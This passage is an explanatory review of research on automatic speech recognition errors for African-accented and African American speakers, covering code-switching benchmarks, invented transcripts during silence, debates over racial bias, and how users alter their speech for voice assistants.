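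No American or British speakers read the same lists. A better test would have Nigerians and Americans read identical sentences, once with "Mary" and once with "Chiamaka". The increase in errors from "Mary" to "Chiamaka" would show the effect of the name, and the difference between the groups on "Mary" would show the effect of the accent.

Sahara's results warrant the usual caution, because Intron both built the system and recorded the clips. The first version's 1.81% error rate on commands is especially odd, because it was lower than the second version's, while its error rate on names was twice as high. The first version's training material may have contained very similar commands.

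AfriVox-v2, Intron's test of African languages, shows a much smaller effect. Awobade and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash had a WER of 31.72% on sentences containing names, compared with 32.82% on general material. This would make sense if African names are difficult mainly because they are unexpected in English text. But the score covers every word in the sentence, and usually only one or two of those words are names, so it could hide a large effect on names.

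### When a sentence contains two languages

Many Africans switch between English and another language within a conversation or a sentence. Researchers call this code-switching. In "mo love airports, but mo hate flying", for example, "mo" is Yoruba for "I".

Most recognisers are designed for one language at a time. Whisper starts each transcript with a language label, which the user supplies or the system guesses, and the label affects the probability of every word after it. In English, the Yoruba word "mo" is very unlikely between "but" and "hate". The English version of NVIDIA's Parakeet transcribed the sentence as "Molov Airport Bomo eight flying". It also lost "love" and "hate", because it joined "mo" to the English words around it or got the next word wrong. Whisper transcribed the whole sentence correctly, so a language label doesn't always prevent a correct transcript.

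*AfriSwitch* (Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji, 2026) is the widest test of mixed-language speech in Africa. It has 61.36 hours of speech from YouTube videos and podcasts in 16 languages and varieties, with 78,333 switches between languages. One measure of mixing is the percentage of words outside the main language, so a sentence with seven Swahili words and three English words scores 30. The average score ranges from 4.19 for Nigerian Pidgin, whose English-derived words mostly belong to the language itself, to 28.20 for Akan.

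Swahili and Akan speakers mixed languages in similar proportions, as measured by their mixing scores, but Swahili speakers switched 10.29 times per clip and Akan speakers only 2.89 times. Swahili clips are longer, but even per minute the Swahili speakers switched about twice as often. They tended to use short bursts of English, while the Akan speakers used longer stretches.

The researchers tested five systems on 12 of the languages. Sahara V2.5 had the lowest average WER (35.93%), followed by Meta's Omnilingual (51.46%), Gemini 3.6 (55.05%), ElevenLabs (56.48%) and the older Sahara V2 (59.90%). The paper says Sahara V2.5 scored best in ten languages, but its table shows nine, since ElevenLabs did slightly better on Afrikaans. All three authors work for Intron.

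Even these scores overstate how well the systems would work in practice, because the researchers gave each system the main language of every clip. A phone or a call centre often wouldn't have that information.

WER can also hide the loss of the English words. In one clip, a Swahili speaker describing building work says "plaster work" in English. Omnilingual wrote mostly fluent Swahili but left out the English, so a reader can't tell from the transcript what kind of work the builders were doing. Across a collection, such deletions change the error rate only slightly, because most of the words are in the main language.

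Like AfriVox-v2, *AfriSwitch* mainly tests African languages, not accented English. It also has no unmixed speech from the same speakers, so its results don't isolate the effect of mixing languages. Sahara V2's WER on Yoruba is 89.66% on *AfriSwitch* and 27.12% on unscripted speech in AfriVox-v2. Mixing may account for much of that difference, but the recordings also differ, and *AfriSwitch* counts a missing Yoruba tone mark as an error, which many other tests don't.

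### Counting errors where the language changes

Okocha and Grant (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested 11 systems on 2,000 short clips of mixed English and Yoruba. Besides WER, they calculated how often each system made an error on the first word after a switch between languages. In the airport sentence, those words are "love", the second "mo", and "hate".

They argue that these words should be scored separately because one overall rate can make two different systems look equal. Parakeet had a WER of 66.1%, and Kimi-Audio, a general audio model that follows written instructions, had a WER of 66.2%. At the switches, Kimi-Audio got 66.8% of the words wrong and Parakeet got 68.9% wrong, a small but statistically significant difference. Across all the systems, a lower WER mostly went with fewer errors on English words and was almost unrelated to errors on Yoruba words.

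Okocha and Grant attribute this to English supplying most of the words. That is only part of the explanation here, because the error rates imply that roughly half the words are Yoruba. More importantly, almost every system failed on Yoruba, so those failures can't affect the ranking. The eight systems that transcribed reasonably faithfully got 33% to 46% of the English words and at least 96.6% of the Yoruba words wrong.

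The systems got 95% to 100% of words wrong when the speaker switched into Yoruba, but they did about as badly on Yoruba everywhere else. The error rate on English was 40% to 53% just after a switch, several points above the overall English rate. Switching itself therefore seems to cause some errors on English words, but far fewer than the systems' inability to recognize Yoruba causes.

Three of the general audio models had error rates above 100% because they added so many words. Qwen2-Audio, for instance, copied part of its written instructions into 32% of the transcripts. In a smaller test, a more direct instruction cut the share from 33.7% to 0.2%.

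Other recognisers may also invent more text when languages mix. In *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026), six existing systems produced overlong transcripts wholly unrelated to the speech for 0.3% to 1.8% of mixed-language clips, but for no more than 0.014% of English ones. The mixed clips weren't African, so the study gives no rate for speech that mixes English and Yoruba.

### Why a recogniser writes during silence

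When a recording contains only room noise, the encoder's output does little to make any one word more likely than another, so whether the decoder outputs text or stops depends mostly on the training transcripts. Once the decoder has output "thank you", those words make "for watching" more likely, and it can complete a sentence that nobody spoke. Researchers call such invented text hallucination.

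How often Whisper invents text depends heavily on what counts as text. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, ran Whisper-large-v3 on 42 clips of room noise. It wrote words for 61.9% of them and something, even if only a full stop, for all 42. It also wrote words for 97% of 600 music clips. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the same model produced text for 40.3% of a different set of non-speech clips.

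AfriSpeech-MultiBench includes clips that contain no speech, taken from its African parliamentary recordings. On these clips, Ashungafac and colleagues report a word error rate of 41.90% for Whisper-large-v3, 44.48% for GPT-4o Transcribe, 211.62% for one version of Parakeet and 0% for Sahara V2.

These figures depend on "abcxyz", the dummy word that replaces empty transcripts. When the reference is empty and the system outputs nothing, both become "abcxyz" and the clip has no errors. If the system outputs one word, that counts as one substitution, a word error rate of 100%. If it outputs "thank you for watching", that counts as one substitution and three insertions, or 400%.

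The score is therefore the average number of invented words per clip, multiplied by 100. Whisper's 41.90% could mean that it wrote one word in about 42% of the clips, or four words in about 10% of them. Whisper can't have written words in more than 42% of the clips, though it may have written only punctuation or fillers, which the clean-up removes, in others. Reporting the share of clips with any words would have been clearer.

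Nine of the 19 systems scored between 40% and 46%, even though they come from different companies and have different designs. This may be because some of the clips contain faint speech that the transcribers left out. If so, the systems would have been penalized for transcribing real words, and Sahara's perfect score would partly reflect the same transcription habits in its training data. Someone would have to listen to the clips to find out.

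The benchmark also contains speech with deliberate pauses. Whisper's WER on those clips was 22.89%, and Sahara V2's is listed as 7.59% in the table but 11.23% in the text. Some of these clips, and some of the benchmark's very short ones, come from European speeches or the AMI meetings, so they don't measure African accents alone.

A system can avoid inventing text by writing less, but it may then miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper that its developers had further trained for Malay, using some non-speech recordings. It wrote words for only 16.7% of the room-noise clips, but it recovered 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for Whisper-large-v3. He then trained Whisper on silent clips and synthetic recordings of phrases it often invents, such as "thank you for watching". His best version wrote words for 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 82.7% of the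 spoken phrases.

### Invented sentences in real conversations

*Careless Whisper*, by Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), first drew wide attention to invented text. In April and May 2023, the researchers ran 13,140 short recordings of interviews in the United States through OpenAI's Whisper service. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper invented text in 1.4% of the recordings. In one, a speaker described calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller".

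The researchers judged 38% of the inventions harmful because they contained violence, false facts about people, or false claims of authority. The true rate of invention was probably higher than 1.4%, because the researchers looked for text that changed between two runs and would have missed any sentence that Whisper invented identically both times.

OpenAI's service invented text for 1.7% of recordings of people with aphasia, compared with 1.2% for the other speakers. Long pauses were one of the strongest predictors of invented text. By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated the service, it still invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings originally affected.

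Later evidence contradicts Koenecke and colleagues' conclusion that the problem was specific to OpenAI, which they reached after finding no invented text when they ran the 187 recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others. In *HALAS* (2026), a collection of recordings for studying invented text, every system tested invented text in 21.4% to 43.8% of the utterances. Those rates don't apply to ordinary dictation. Zolkepli searched 8,000 clips from each of several collections for two obvious signs of invention, endless repetition and words where nobody spoke. He found them in 54.7% of clips from noisy YouTube audio but only 0.05% of clips from European parliamentary speeches. A benchmark of clean speech can therefore make the problem look almost nonexistent.

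### Whether African accents make it worse

The evidence doesn't establish that African accents raise the rate of invented text. *Careless Whisper* found no significant difference for African American speakers, but only 27 took part, and they weren't speakers of African-accented English. The paper suggests that non-native speakers could be at greater risk if they pause more often, but it didn't test this.

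The closest evidence comes from *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine recognisers on Common Voice recordings grouped by accent. Whisper-large-v3 inserted 9.62 extra words per hundred for Indian accents, compared with 0.96 for American accents. In one case, it replaced a sentence about an officer named Boyd with "the 1st day of the 1st day of", repeated many times. Whisper-medium, a smaller version, inserted only 1.53 extra words per hundred for the same Indian speakers, so the high rate did not occur in every model.

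Insertions range from invented sentences to single extra words, as when a system writes "my area" for "malaria". For Indian accents, 48% of insertions were what the researchers call syntactic completions, mostly small grammatical words, and another 43% were repetitions.

When Ginjala and colleagues inserted a silence equal to a quarter of each clip's length, Whisper-small's WER for African speakers rose 4.2-fold, from 20.3% to about 85%. The rate for Canadians barely changed. Silence adds no words to mishear, so the likely cause is runaway repetition, which is also the researchers' explanation.

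But the gap between accents almost returned to its original size when more silence was inserted. With Whisper-large-v3, adding silence equal to three-quarters of the clip's length raised the WER for speakers from England from 7.7% to 30.4% and lowered it for Indian speakers from 19.2% to 14.5%. The results should be more consistent if accented speech simply made the decoder more likely to invent text. A few clips with hundreds of repeated words can also change a group's average, especially if the group is small.

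Weilinghoff noticed invented repetitions in the transcripts of his Nigerian and Scottish recordings too. They were most common in passages with poor sound, overlapping speech, long silences or switches to Nigerian Pidgin. The switches to Pidgin affect only the Nigerian recordings, but he doesn't count the repetitions separately for each country, so his study can't show whether they were more common in the Nigerian recordings.

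## Whether the gap is racial bias, and whom it excludes

Researchers who call the accuracy gap for African speakers racial bias often cite a study of African Americans. That study found a large difference in accuracy between Black and white speakers, but it also contains some of the best evidence that accent, rather than race itself, causes the errors.

### Black and white Americans in 2020

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The researchers cut the interviews into short clips and matched them by length and the speaker's age and gender, which left 2,141 clips from each group. The average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system, the most accurate, had rates of 27% and 15%. Apple's,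 the least accurate, had 45% and 23%.

Later papers sometimes misreport these figures. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, give them as 35% and 5%, a gap of 30 percentage points instead of 16.

The averages also don't show how often the transcripts were useless. The WER was above 50% for 23% of clips from Black speakers and 1.6% of clips from white speakers. Black men had the highest average WER, at 41%, compared with 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women.

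Koenecke and colleagues then asked whether the words or the sounds caused the difference. Vocabulary couldn't explain it, since about 99% of the words that each group used appeared somewhere in the output of Google's system. The researchers had no access to the companies' language models, so they used three public ones, including OpenAI's GPT-2, to calculate perplexity, roughly the number of plausible next words at each point. GPT-2's perplexity was 45 for the Black speakers and 55 for the white speakers, so the Black speakers' wording was slightly easier to predict overall. But some African American grammar was harder for the model to predict. "He a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor".

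Finally, Koenecke and colleagues compared 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age had both said, such as "and then a lot of the". Averaged over the five systems, the WER was 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers. The words were identical, so the systems must have had trouble with the sound. The researchers think the likely cause is too little training audio from Black speakers.

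That comparison shows sound alone can produce a large gap, but it can't rule out grammar as another cause, because phrases that both groups said rarely contain grammar that only one group uses. Grammar did matter in Mojarad and Tang's tests, where leaving out "is" or "are" had a larger effect than simplifying consonant clusters.

### Later tests of African American speech

The white speakers in the 2020 study lived in California and the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so regional accents could account for some of the gap. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by choosing 16 native English speakers from Washington State, four from each of four ethnic groups. Each speaker read a list of words in the frame "write ___ today". Across four commercial systems from 2022, the average WER was 15% for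 white speakers, 20% for African Americans, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for Chicano (Mexican American) speakers.

The gap was therefore smaller than in 2020 and not specific to Black speakers. It also varied by system, and IBM's had the same 21% error rate for white and African American speakers. Each group had four people, so one unusual voice could shift any of these averages by several points.

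Scott and colleagues found that vowels accounted for many of the errors. Many people in the region pronounce "cot" and "caught" alike, but the African American speakers more often kept them apart, and this difference was associated with more errors. One system transcribed "caught" as "cot". Errors can therefore occur when a speaker keeps two sounds distinct as well as when a speaker merges them.

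Chang, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English*, tested recognisers built on four models first trained on untranscribed audio. Error rates were 7 to 16 points higher for African American speakers than for white speakers. But the white speakers were recorded in a soundproofed booth, and their recordings scored 3.00 out of 5 on an automatic measure of audio quality, compared with 2.29 for the African American interviews. Part of the gap may come from this difference in recording quality.

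Chang and colleagues also cite a Google model, pre-trained on 12 million hours of YouTube audio, that had an error rate of 11.2% on interviews from the same African American collection. This shows that a recogniser can do fairly well on African American English, but without a matching figure for white speakers, which they don't give, it doesn't show that one can do equally well on both varieties.

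African American English is a different variety from Ghanaian or Kenyan English, so none of these numbers can replace measurements of either. The method of giving speakers from different groups the same words and comparing the transcripts transfers better than the results.

### Speakers from 171 countries

DiChristofano, Shuster and colleagues did this on a much larger scale in *Global Performance Disparities Between English-Language Accents in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022). They used recordings of 2,713 people born in 171 countries reading the same short paragraph about a shopping trip. In 2021 they ran the recordings through services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

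Instead of WER, they used word information lost (WIL), which runs from 0 for a perfect transcript to 1 when no word is right. With H as the number of correct words, and S, D and I as the substitutions, deletions and insertions,

WIL = 1 − H² / ((H + S + D)(H + S + I))

The first bracket is the number of words the person said, and the second is the number the system wrote. If "malaria" becomes "my area", H is zero and WIL is 1, whereas the WER is 200%. WIL can't exceed 1, which limits how far many invented words can raise one speaker's score above everyone else's.

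Native English speakers had an average WIL 0.14 lower than everyone else. The researchers then fitted a regression that also controlled for age, sex, how and when each person learned English, whether their first language was Germanic, and whether they had lived in an English-speaking country. With all three services, people born in NATO countries other than the United States still had a lower WIL than people born outside NATO. The estimated effect would lower a WIL of 0.25 to between 0.19 and 0.21, about as much as having started to speak English six to ten years earlier.

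DiChristofano and colleagues attribute the result to political power. They argue that colonial governments used standard English to rank people, and that American technology companies continue this by serving speakers from allied countries better. But NATO membership is a crude measure of closeness to the United States. When the researchers coded it in January 2022, Australia, Japan, Ireland and Sweden were outside the alliance, as was every African country. Most NATO members are European, so the result could also reflect Europeans' contact with English or the similarity of their languages to it. The Germanic category captures that similarity only partly.

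The category also groups white South Africans, Nigerians and Australians together. The study reports no separate result for sub-Saharan Africa, although Ashungafac and colleagues cite it as finding the highest error rates there.

It does test whether regional settings help. Google had 16 English settings, including five African ones (Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Tanzania). The researchers tried all 16 on every recording and kept each speaker's best score, which a real user couldn't do without already having a correct transcript. Even so, the gap between native speakers and everyone else shrank only from 0.17 to 0.14.

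### Bias as an unequal result

A recogniser's input is sound alone, so race can affect its accuracy only through how people speak, how they were recorded, or which data the developers chose for training and testing.

Researchers who use the term "racial bias" for recognisers usually mean that a system makes more errors for one racial group than for another, whatever its developers intended. The five systems that Koenecke and colleagues tested clearly meet this definition. Finding that pronunciation caused the errors doesn't change that, because a Black user whose words are transcribed wrongly is harmed just as much whatever the cause.

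Others would object that race is the wrong variable, and that accent, recording quality, speaking style and the amount of training data explain the gap. The strongest support for this comes from Koenecke and colleagues' own results. They counted features of African American English in a sample of clips from each place where Black speakers lived:

| Place | Group | Speakers | Median WER | Dialect features per 100 words |
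|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | Black | 21 | 38% | 19 |
| Washington, DC | Black | 39 | 31% | 8.8 |
| Rochester, New York | Black | 13 | 20% | 4.7 |
| Sacramento, California | white | 17 | 18% | – |
| Humboldt County, California | white | 25 | 15% | – |

Black speakers in Rochester used few of these features, and their error rate was close to that of white speakers in Sacramento. If race had an effect apart from speech, their error rate should have been higher. But the sample included only 13 Black speakers from Rochester, and Koenecke and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold for other speakers from the same places. Recording quality could also have widened the differences, since the Princeville interviews were originally on cassette tape.

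Rochester is also the closest these studies come to testing Black speakers of standard British English. If accent explains the gap, a recogniser should transcribe a Black Londoner with a standard accent about as well as a white Londoner with the same accent. Black Britons could still get more errors on average if more of them have accents that the system handles badly, which would make the system racially biased by the first definition.

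White South Africans are a harder case because the benchmarks don't separate South Africans by race, but the AfriSpeech-200 experiments offer a hint. Whisper-medium's error rate on Afrikaans accents was initially less than half its rate on Yoruba accents. After training on mostly Nigerian speech, the two rates were almost equal. The test speakers' race and accents were the same both times, so the training must have caused the change. Many Afrikaans speakers aren't white, so this is not a comparison of races, but it shows how strongly accuracy can depend on whose speech a developer uses for training.

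Metzger and colleagues also found large gaps for Irish and Vietnamese English, so a speaker need not be Black for the gap to be large. Sanabria, Bogoychev and colleagues (2023), in *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus*, recorded almost 40 hours of video calls between friends, and every model they tested did worse on Indian, Jamaican and Nigerian English. A system can be biased against several groups at once, but a developer who wanted to fix these errors would learn more from sorting speakers by accent than by race.

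For African-accented English, accent and training data are the better-supported causes of the gap. That doesn't settle whether it is fair to call the gap "racial bias", since most of the people affected are Black and their speech is scarce in training data for historical reasons.

### Design choices as language policy

Cunningham and colleagues focus on that history. A language policy is usually a government decision, such as which language schools will use. They apply the term to decisions in software: which recordings to train on, how to count errors, which word sequences to treat as likely, and what to do when the software doesn't support a speaker's variety. A company may make these decisions without intending them as policy. If its transcription guidelines require standard spelling, its language model assigns a low probability to a switch from English to Swahili, and its phone line falls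 back to English when it can't recognize a caller's speech, a Kenyan who mixes languages meets the same obstacle at each stage.

Cunningham and colleagues build on two older ideas. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu treated a prestigious way of speaking as a kind of capital that brings jobs and status. Jonathan Rosa and Nelson Flores, who study language and race, describe a "white listening subject", a way of listening in which white middle-class speech counts as neutral and other speakers sound deficient whatever they say. Cunningham and colleagues argue that a recogniser reproduces this way of listening when its data and standards come mostly from dominant groups.

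Metzger and colleagues make a similar argument about benchmarks, with more evidence. No regulator tells developers which tests to use, but nearly all developers test mainstream American English, often in several settings. Even when a test includes other accents, the average can hide poor results on them. Accented English makes up only 29 of the roughly 1,800 transcribed hours in VoxPopuli, or 1.6%. If a new system made 20 more errors per hundred words on that part, the error rate for the whole collection would rise by only about 0.3 points.

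This view fits the Irish and Vietnamese cases, since neither accent has the standing of standard American English. It also explains why accuracy for Afrikaans accents could fall once the training data favored Nigerians. It fits the Black speaker of standard British English less well. A prejudiced human listener might think less of that person's English after seeing their face, but a recogniser that gets the same sounds should write the same words whoever is speaking. The idea of the white listening subject therefore applies to software only indirectly, through the people who select recordings, write reference transcripts and decide which errors are tolerable.

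Cunningham and colleagues report no experiment, and their theory is loose enough to fit almost any accent gap. Testing it would require changing one of these policies and seeing whether the gap shrinks. Google's African settings partly test the most visible policy, the menu of supported varieties, and adding them didn't remove the gap for non-native speakers. Changing the training data, as the AfriSpeech-200 experiments did, has had much larger effects.

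### From one error to missing data

Suppose a Ghanaian woman in London asks her phone to call her brother Kwabena, and it offers to call "Robin". If each attempt had an independent 25% chance of failing, the chance of three failures in a row would be under 2%. But an error caused by her accent, or by a name to which the system assigns a low probability, will probably happen every time. Repeating herself helps much more when the error comes from temporary noise, such as a passing bus.

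She can type the name if the phone has a screen, but she can't use a device or service that works only by voice. DiChristofano and colleagues compare this to a print disability, a term that covers people who can't read printed material for many different reasons. In their view, voice-only products could create a new disability of this kind. Speakers of languages such as Wolof or Igbo may be excluded before transcription begins, because the system doesn't support their language. WER doesn't record that failure, since there is no transcript to score.

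She may then stop using the tool. If the company trains on its customers' recordings, it will have less speech like hers to train on, and its next version may be worse for other Ghanaians.

An invented example shows how fast this could happen. Say 5% of a service's users have African accents, and 40% of them leave each year, compared with 10% of everyone else. With no new users, the share with African accents falls to 2.3% after two years and 1.5% after three. In the earlier example of how training averages errors, an adjustment that helped African speakers stopped being worthwhile when their share fell below about 2%.

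Researchers have measured the first step, the error, many times, but the later steps have much weaker support. Evidence that people repeat themselves or give up comes mostly from American users' own accounts. Cunningham and colleagues want auditors to count corrections, refusals and abandoned attempts, but present no such counts. They argue, as do DiChristofano and colleagues, that losing users leads to worse data, but neither group measures this effect. A company could check for it by comparing how long customers with different accents stay and how much of their speech enters its training data.

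DiChristofano and colleagues quote Amazon's 2018 claim that Alexa's understanding would improve as more people with various accents spoke to it. That may be true for people who keep talking to Alexa.

The loop also depends on how a developer gets its data. OpenAI trained the first Whisper on recordings from the internet, so a Ghanaian who stopped using it would not have removed any Ghanaian broadcasts from that collection. Poor service can also create an opening for a competitor, as it did for Intron. But data can get worse even if no one leaves. DiChristofano and colleagues point out that when transcribers mishear an unfamiliar accent, a system trained on their transcripts learns the mistakes.

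Not everyone wants a machine to understand their speech. Cunningham and colleagues argue that communities that have been surveilled may have good reason to refuse, and should be able to decide when a system listens and what it keeps. Recording more African speakers without giving them that choice could do harm even if it improves accuracy.

### Accent and discrimination law

Unequal accuracy could matter legally where software helps to judge people. Koenecke and colleagues mention employers who use speech recognition to evaluate job interviews automatically and courts that use it to transcribe hearings. An applicant could lose points because the software transcribed words they didn't say.

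The legal discussion in these studies is thin and concerns human decisions. DiChristofano and colleagues note that the US Civil Rights Act prohibits discrimination based on national origin, but that American employers can still pass over applicants because of their accents. They cite a 1991 article by the legal scholar Mari Matsuda, written long before employers could use software to transcribe and score interviews. The article doesn't settle whether an employer would be liable if the software mistranscribed a Nigerian applicant more often than an American one.

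## Why speakers change how they talk to machines

When a phone offers to call "Robin" instead of Kwabena, the caller may repeat the name more slowly or try to say it as an American would. Linguists call it speech accommodation when speakers change their pronunciation, pace or wording to suit a listener. People do this with each other too, but a human listener usually also makes an effort to understand.

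The main studies of how users adapt to recognition errors took place in the United States, mostly with African Americans, so they are only indirect evidence about speakers of African-accented English.

### Accommodation between people

In the 1970s, Howard Giles and other social psychologists developed accommodation theory, which starts from the observation that people often talk more like the person they are talking to. A Ghanaian nurse in London might use more British vowels with a patient than with her sister. *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) describes such changes in grammar, pronunciation and melody. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) explains that speakers may want to seem closer or more likeable, or to project a persona, and that they don't always notice they are doing it.

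Many Black Americans call this "code-switching", a term linguists also use for mixing languages. They usually mean shifting from African American English towards standard English, for example at work. That can take effort. Liang and Wassink cite research suggesting that people who use different dialects in different settings have to suppress the one that doesn't fit.

When two people misunderstand each other, the listener usually helps sort it out. If a pharmacist isn't sure what the Lagos doctor said, she can ask "fifteen or fifty?", and the doctor then knows to stress the end of the word. After a few minutes, the pharmacist will probably also be used to the doctor's vowels.

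### When the listener is a device

Voice assistants rarely give such precise feedback. *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching* (Harrington, Garg and colleagues, 2022) studied 30 Black adults aged 50 or older from lower-income neighbourhoods in Chicago and Detroit. The participants wrote down health questions for five days, discussed them in interviews, and then tried a Google Home speaker, making 12 or 13 requests each on average. More than half had never used a smart speaker before.

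All but two participants had trouble waking the device, which required "Hey Google" or "Okay Google". Many said "Hi Google" or just "Google". When nothing happened, they repeated themselves, raised their voices or pronounced the phrase more carefully. This didn't help because they were using the wrong words, so they ended up asking a researcher or rereading the instructions.

Google Home also cut people off. One participant mentioned being borderline diabetic and asked for information on preventing diabetes. The device captured the question only up to "is there any information" and gave general facts about glucose intolerance.

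At other times it replied that it didn't know how to help, even when a different wording would have worked. One woman asked "how do I find if I'm diabetic" without success. When she asked "what do I do if I'm diabetic" instead, she got the early signs and symptoms she wanted. Another participant got a list of eight blood pressure drugs after rephrasing a request.

A speaker who gets no useful reply can't tell whether the problem was the wording, the timing or the accent, so they have to guess what to change each time they try again.

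Harrington and colleagues argue that cultural background explains many of these breakdowns better than age does. Their study can't separate the two, because every participant was Black and at least 50. Earlier studies of older adults had also found trouble with wake phrases. But several participants connected the problem to dialect. Some said they avoided words such as "fixin'" or spoke with less inflection, and some gave up on asking a question.

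### What people do after an error

Liang and Wassink conducted the widest survey of these responses. Between July 2023 and August 2025, they recruited 494 people in four parts of the United States and analysed answers from the 215 who were eligible and had nearly completed the questionnaire. Participants in Atlanta were mostly Black, those in Miami Beach were mainly Caribbean Hispanic or Black, and those in Tucson were mostly Native American. The Gulf Coast group included Black and French Creole speakers.

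The table shows the percentage of participants who chose each response to a recognition problem. They could choose several. A dash means a site's questionnaire didn't offer that option, and the total for that option leaves out that site.

| Response | Atlanta (86 people) | Gulf Coast (61) | Miami Beach (43) | Tucson (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the words | 87.2 | 75.4 | 83.7 | 84.0 | 82.8 |
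| Change speech or code-switch | 58.1 | – | – | – | – |
| Speak louder | – | 59.0 | 83.7 | 88.0 | 72.9 |
| Slow down | – | 68.9 | 72.1 | 76.0 | 71.3 |
| Enunciate more | – | 47.5 | 83.7 | 84.0 | 66.7 |
| Change words or phrases | – | 54.1 | 60.5 | 72.0 | 59.7 |
| Imitate the voice assistant | 16.3 | 26.2 | 46.5 | 28.0 | 26.5 |
| Ask someone else to do it | 10.5 | 21.3 | 37.2 | 36.0 | 21.9 |
| Do the task by hand | – | 59.0 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 69.0 |
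| Stop using it | 47.7 | 36.1 | 55.8 | 80.0 | 49.8 |

People in Atlanta answered an earlier version of the questionnaire, which had one broad option for changing their speech, while the other sites had four specific ones. Atlanta's 58.1% therefore doesn't mean that people there adapted less.

Some participants described changing more than their volume and speed. One from the Gulf Coast said, "I put on my white voice when I use it." Another from the same region said the slow, deliberate pronunciation that worked was like "talking to a foreigner".

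The 49.8% who stopped are harder to interpret. Liang and Wassink describe them as having stopped completely, but the questionnaire listed "I just stop using it" among ways to deal with a problem, so some people may have meant that they put the phone down and tried again the next day. Every participant also reported using voice technology regularly, so 80% of the Tucson group are unlikely to have given it up for good. They may have abandoned one device and kept another.

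Of the respondents, 53.5% agreed that voice technologies don't seem to consider their cultural, ethnic or racial background, which Liang and Wassink classify as exclusion. The share ranged from 44.2% in Atlanta to 72.0% in Tucson. Across all sites, 36.7% said that speaking clearly enough took too much physical effort, and 27.4% felt self-conscious about how they spoke.

About 81% of participants still expected the technology to recognise their speech at least three-quarters of the time, and 75.5% would give voice samples to improve it. One Atlanta participant, left "embarrassed, sad, and defeated" by errors, was willing to contribute but wanted to be paid. The general public might be less willing, since people who volunteer for a study of voice technology probably care more about it than most.

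The researchers found participants through word of mouth, advertisements, community centres, a university and a conference of Black engineers, so the percentages don't represent whole communities. They also depend on participants' memories of what they do. The survey had no comparison group of standard American English speakers, who surely repeat themselves to their phones too, so it can't show how much extra work its participants do.

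### Changes in pace and pitch

Cohn and Mengesha (2024), in *African American English speakers’ pitch variation and rate adjustments*, compared speech to an imagined voice assistant with speech to an imagined friend or relative and to an imagined stranger. According to AIP Publishing's *Machine Listening* (2024), the study used 153 recordings of 19 Black adults, all of whom had had problems with voice technology. The participants asked the assistant their questions more slowly and with less variation in pitch. This fits the reduced inflection that some of the older adults in Chicago and Detroit described.

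These changes did not vary with how often speakers reported recognition errors. People may therefore have a fixed way of talking to devices, which they use before anything goes wrong. But since all 19 speakers had experienced errors, the study can't show whether those errors created the habit.

*Prosodic Differences in Human- and Alexa-Directed Speech, but Similar Local Intelligibility Adjustments* (2021) recorded 53 people in scripted conversations with Amazon's Alexa and with a human. They too spoke more slowly to the machine, but their pitch was higher and varied more. The reason for the disagreement is unclear, but the Alexa study used real exchanges containing very expressive interjections, which could have made people livelier than they would be with an imagined device.

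The same experiment included staged errors. Whether Alexa or the human appeared to mishear a word, participants repeated it louder and more slowly, and made its vowel more different from the vowel in the wrong word. Speakers can adjust the vowel this way only if they know what the wrong word was, which "Sorry, I didn't get that" doesn't reveal.

Speaking slowly to a device is not specific to African Americans. Adults often speak louder and slower to a device because they expect it to understand less than a person would, according to Speech Technology's *Not So Natural Language*. Shifting dialect is different. Mengesha and colleagues cite an earlier finding that speakers lengthen their vowels after an error, but note that this isn't a feature of any regional dialect. Measuring pace and pitch alone can't show which vowels or grammar someone changes when putting on a "white voice".

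### Whether altered speech reduces errors

Many users say that changing their speech works. One participant in Mengesha and colleagues' study reported different results when she didn't use her dialect, and another said that speaking clearly and avoiding slang usually helped.

These accounts share a weakness, because people mostly change their speech after a failure. Suppose 40% of failures come from passing noise and would disappear on a second attempt. Someone who always slows down after a failure would succeed on at least 40% of second attempts, even if this had no effect, and might reasonably conclude that slowing down works.

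There is some indirect evidence that moving towards standard English helps. Koenecke and colleagues found low transcription error rates for Black speakers in Rochester, who used few features of African American English. Mojarad and Tang's results also suggest that a person who says "she is happy" instead of "she happy" may get a better transcript. But neither study compared the same people before and after they changed their speech.

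Exaggerated speech could also cause errors. Long pauses between words can lead a device to cut the speaker off, as in the question about diabetes. They may also trigger runaway repetition. Silences that Ginjala and colleagues inserted into recordings seem to have done this, although artificial silence isn't the same as a natural pause.

Drawing out a vowel might be risky too. If a Nigerian who pronounces "leave" and "live" alike says "live" very slowly, the extra length could make the recognizer more likely to output "leave", though it would help if the speaker meant "leave". This is a prediction from how the sounds differ, not a measured result.

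Researchers could directly test whether the voice people use for devices affects recognition by recording the same people saying the same sentences in that voice and in their ordinary one, then comparing the word error rates (WERs) from one recogniser. They should also have speakers repeat sentences without changing their voice, to show how many errors disappear through repetition alone. Cohn and Mengesha's recordings would be a good start, because they contain the same questions addressed to an assistant, a friend or relative, and a stranger.

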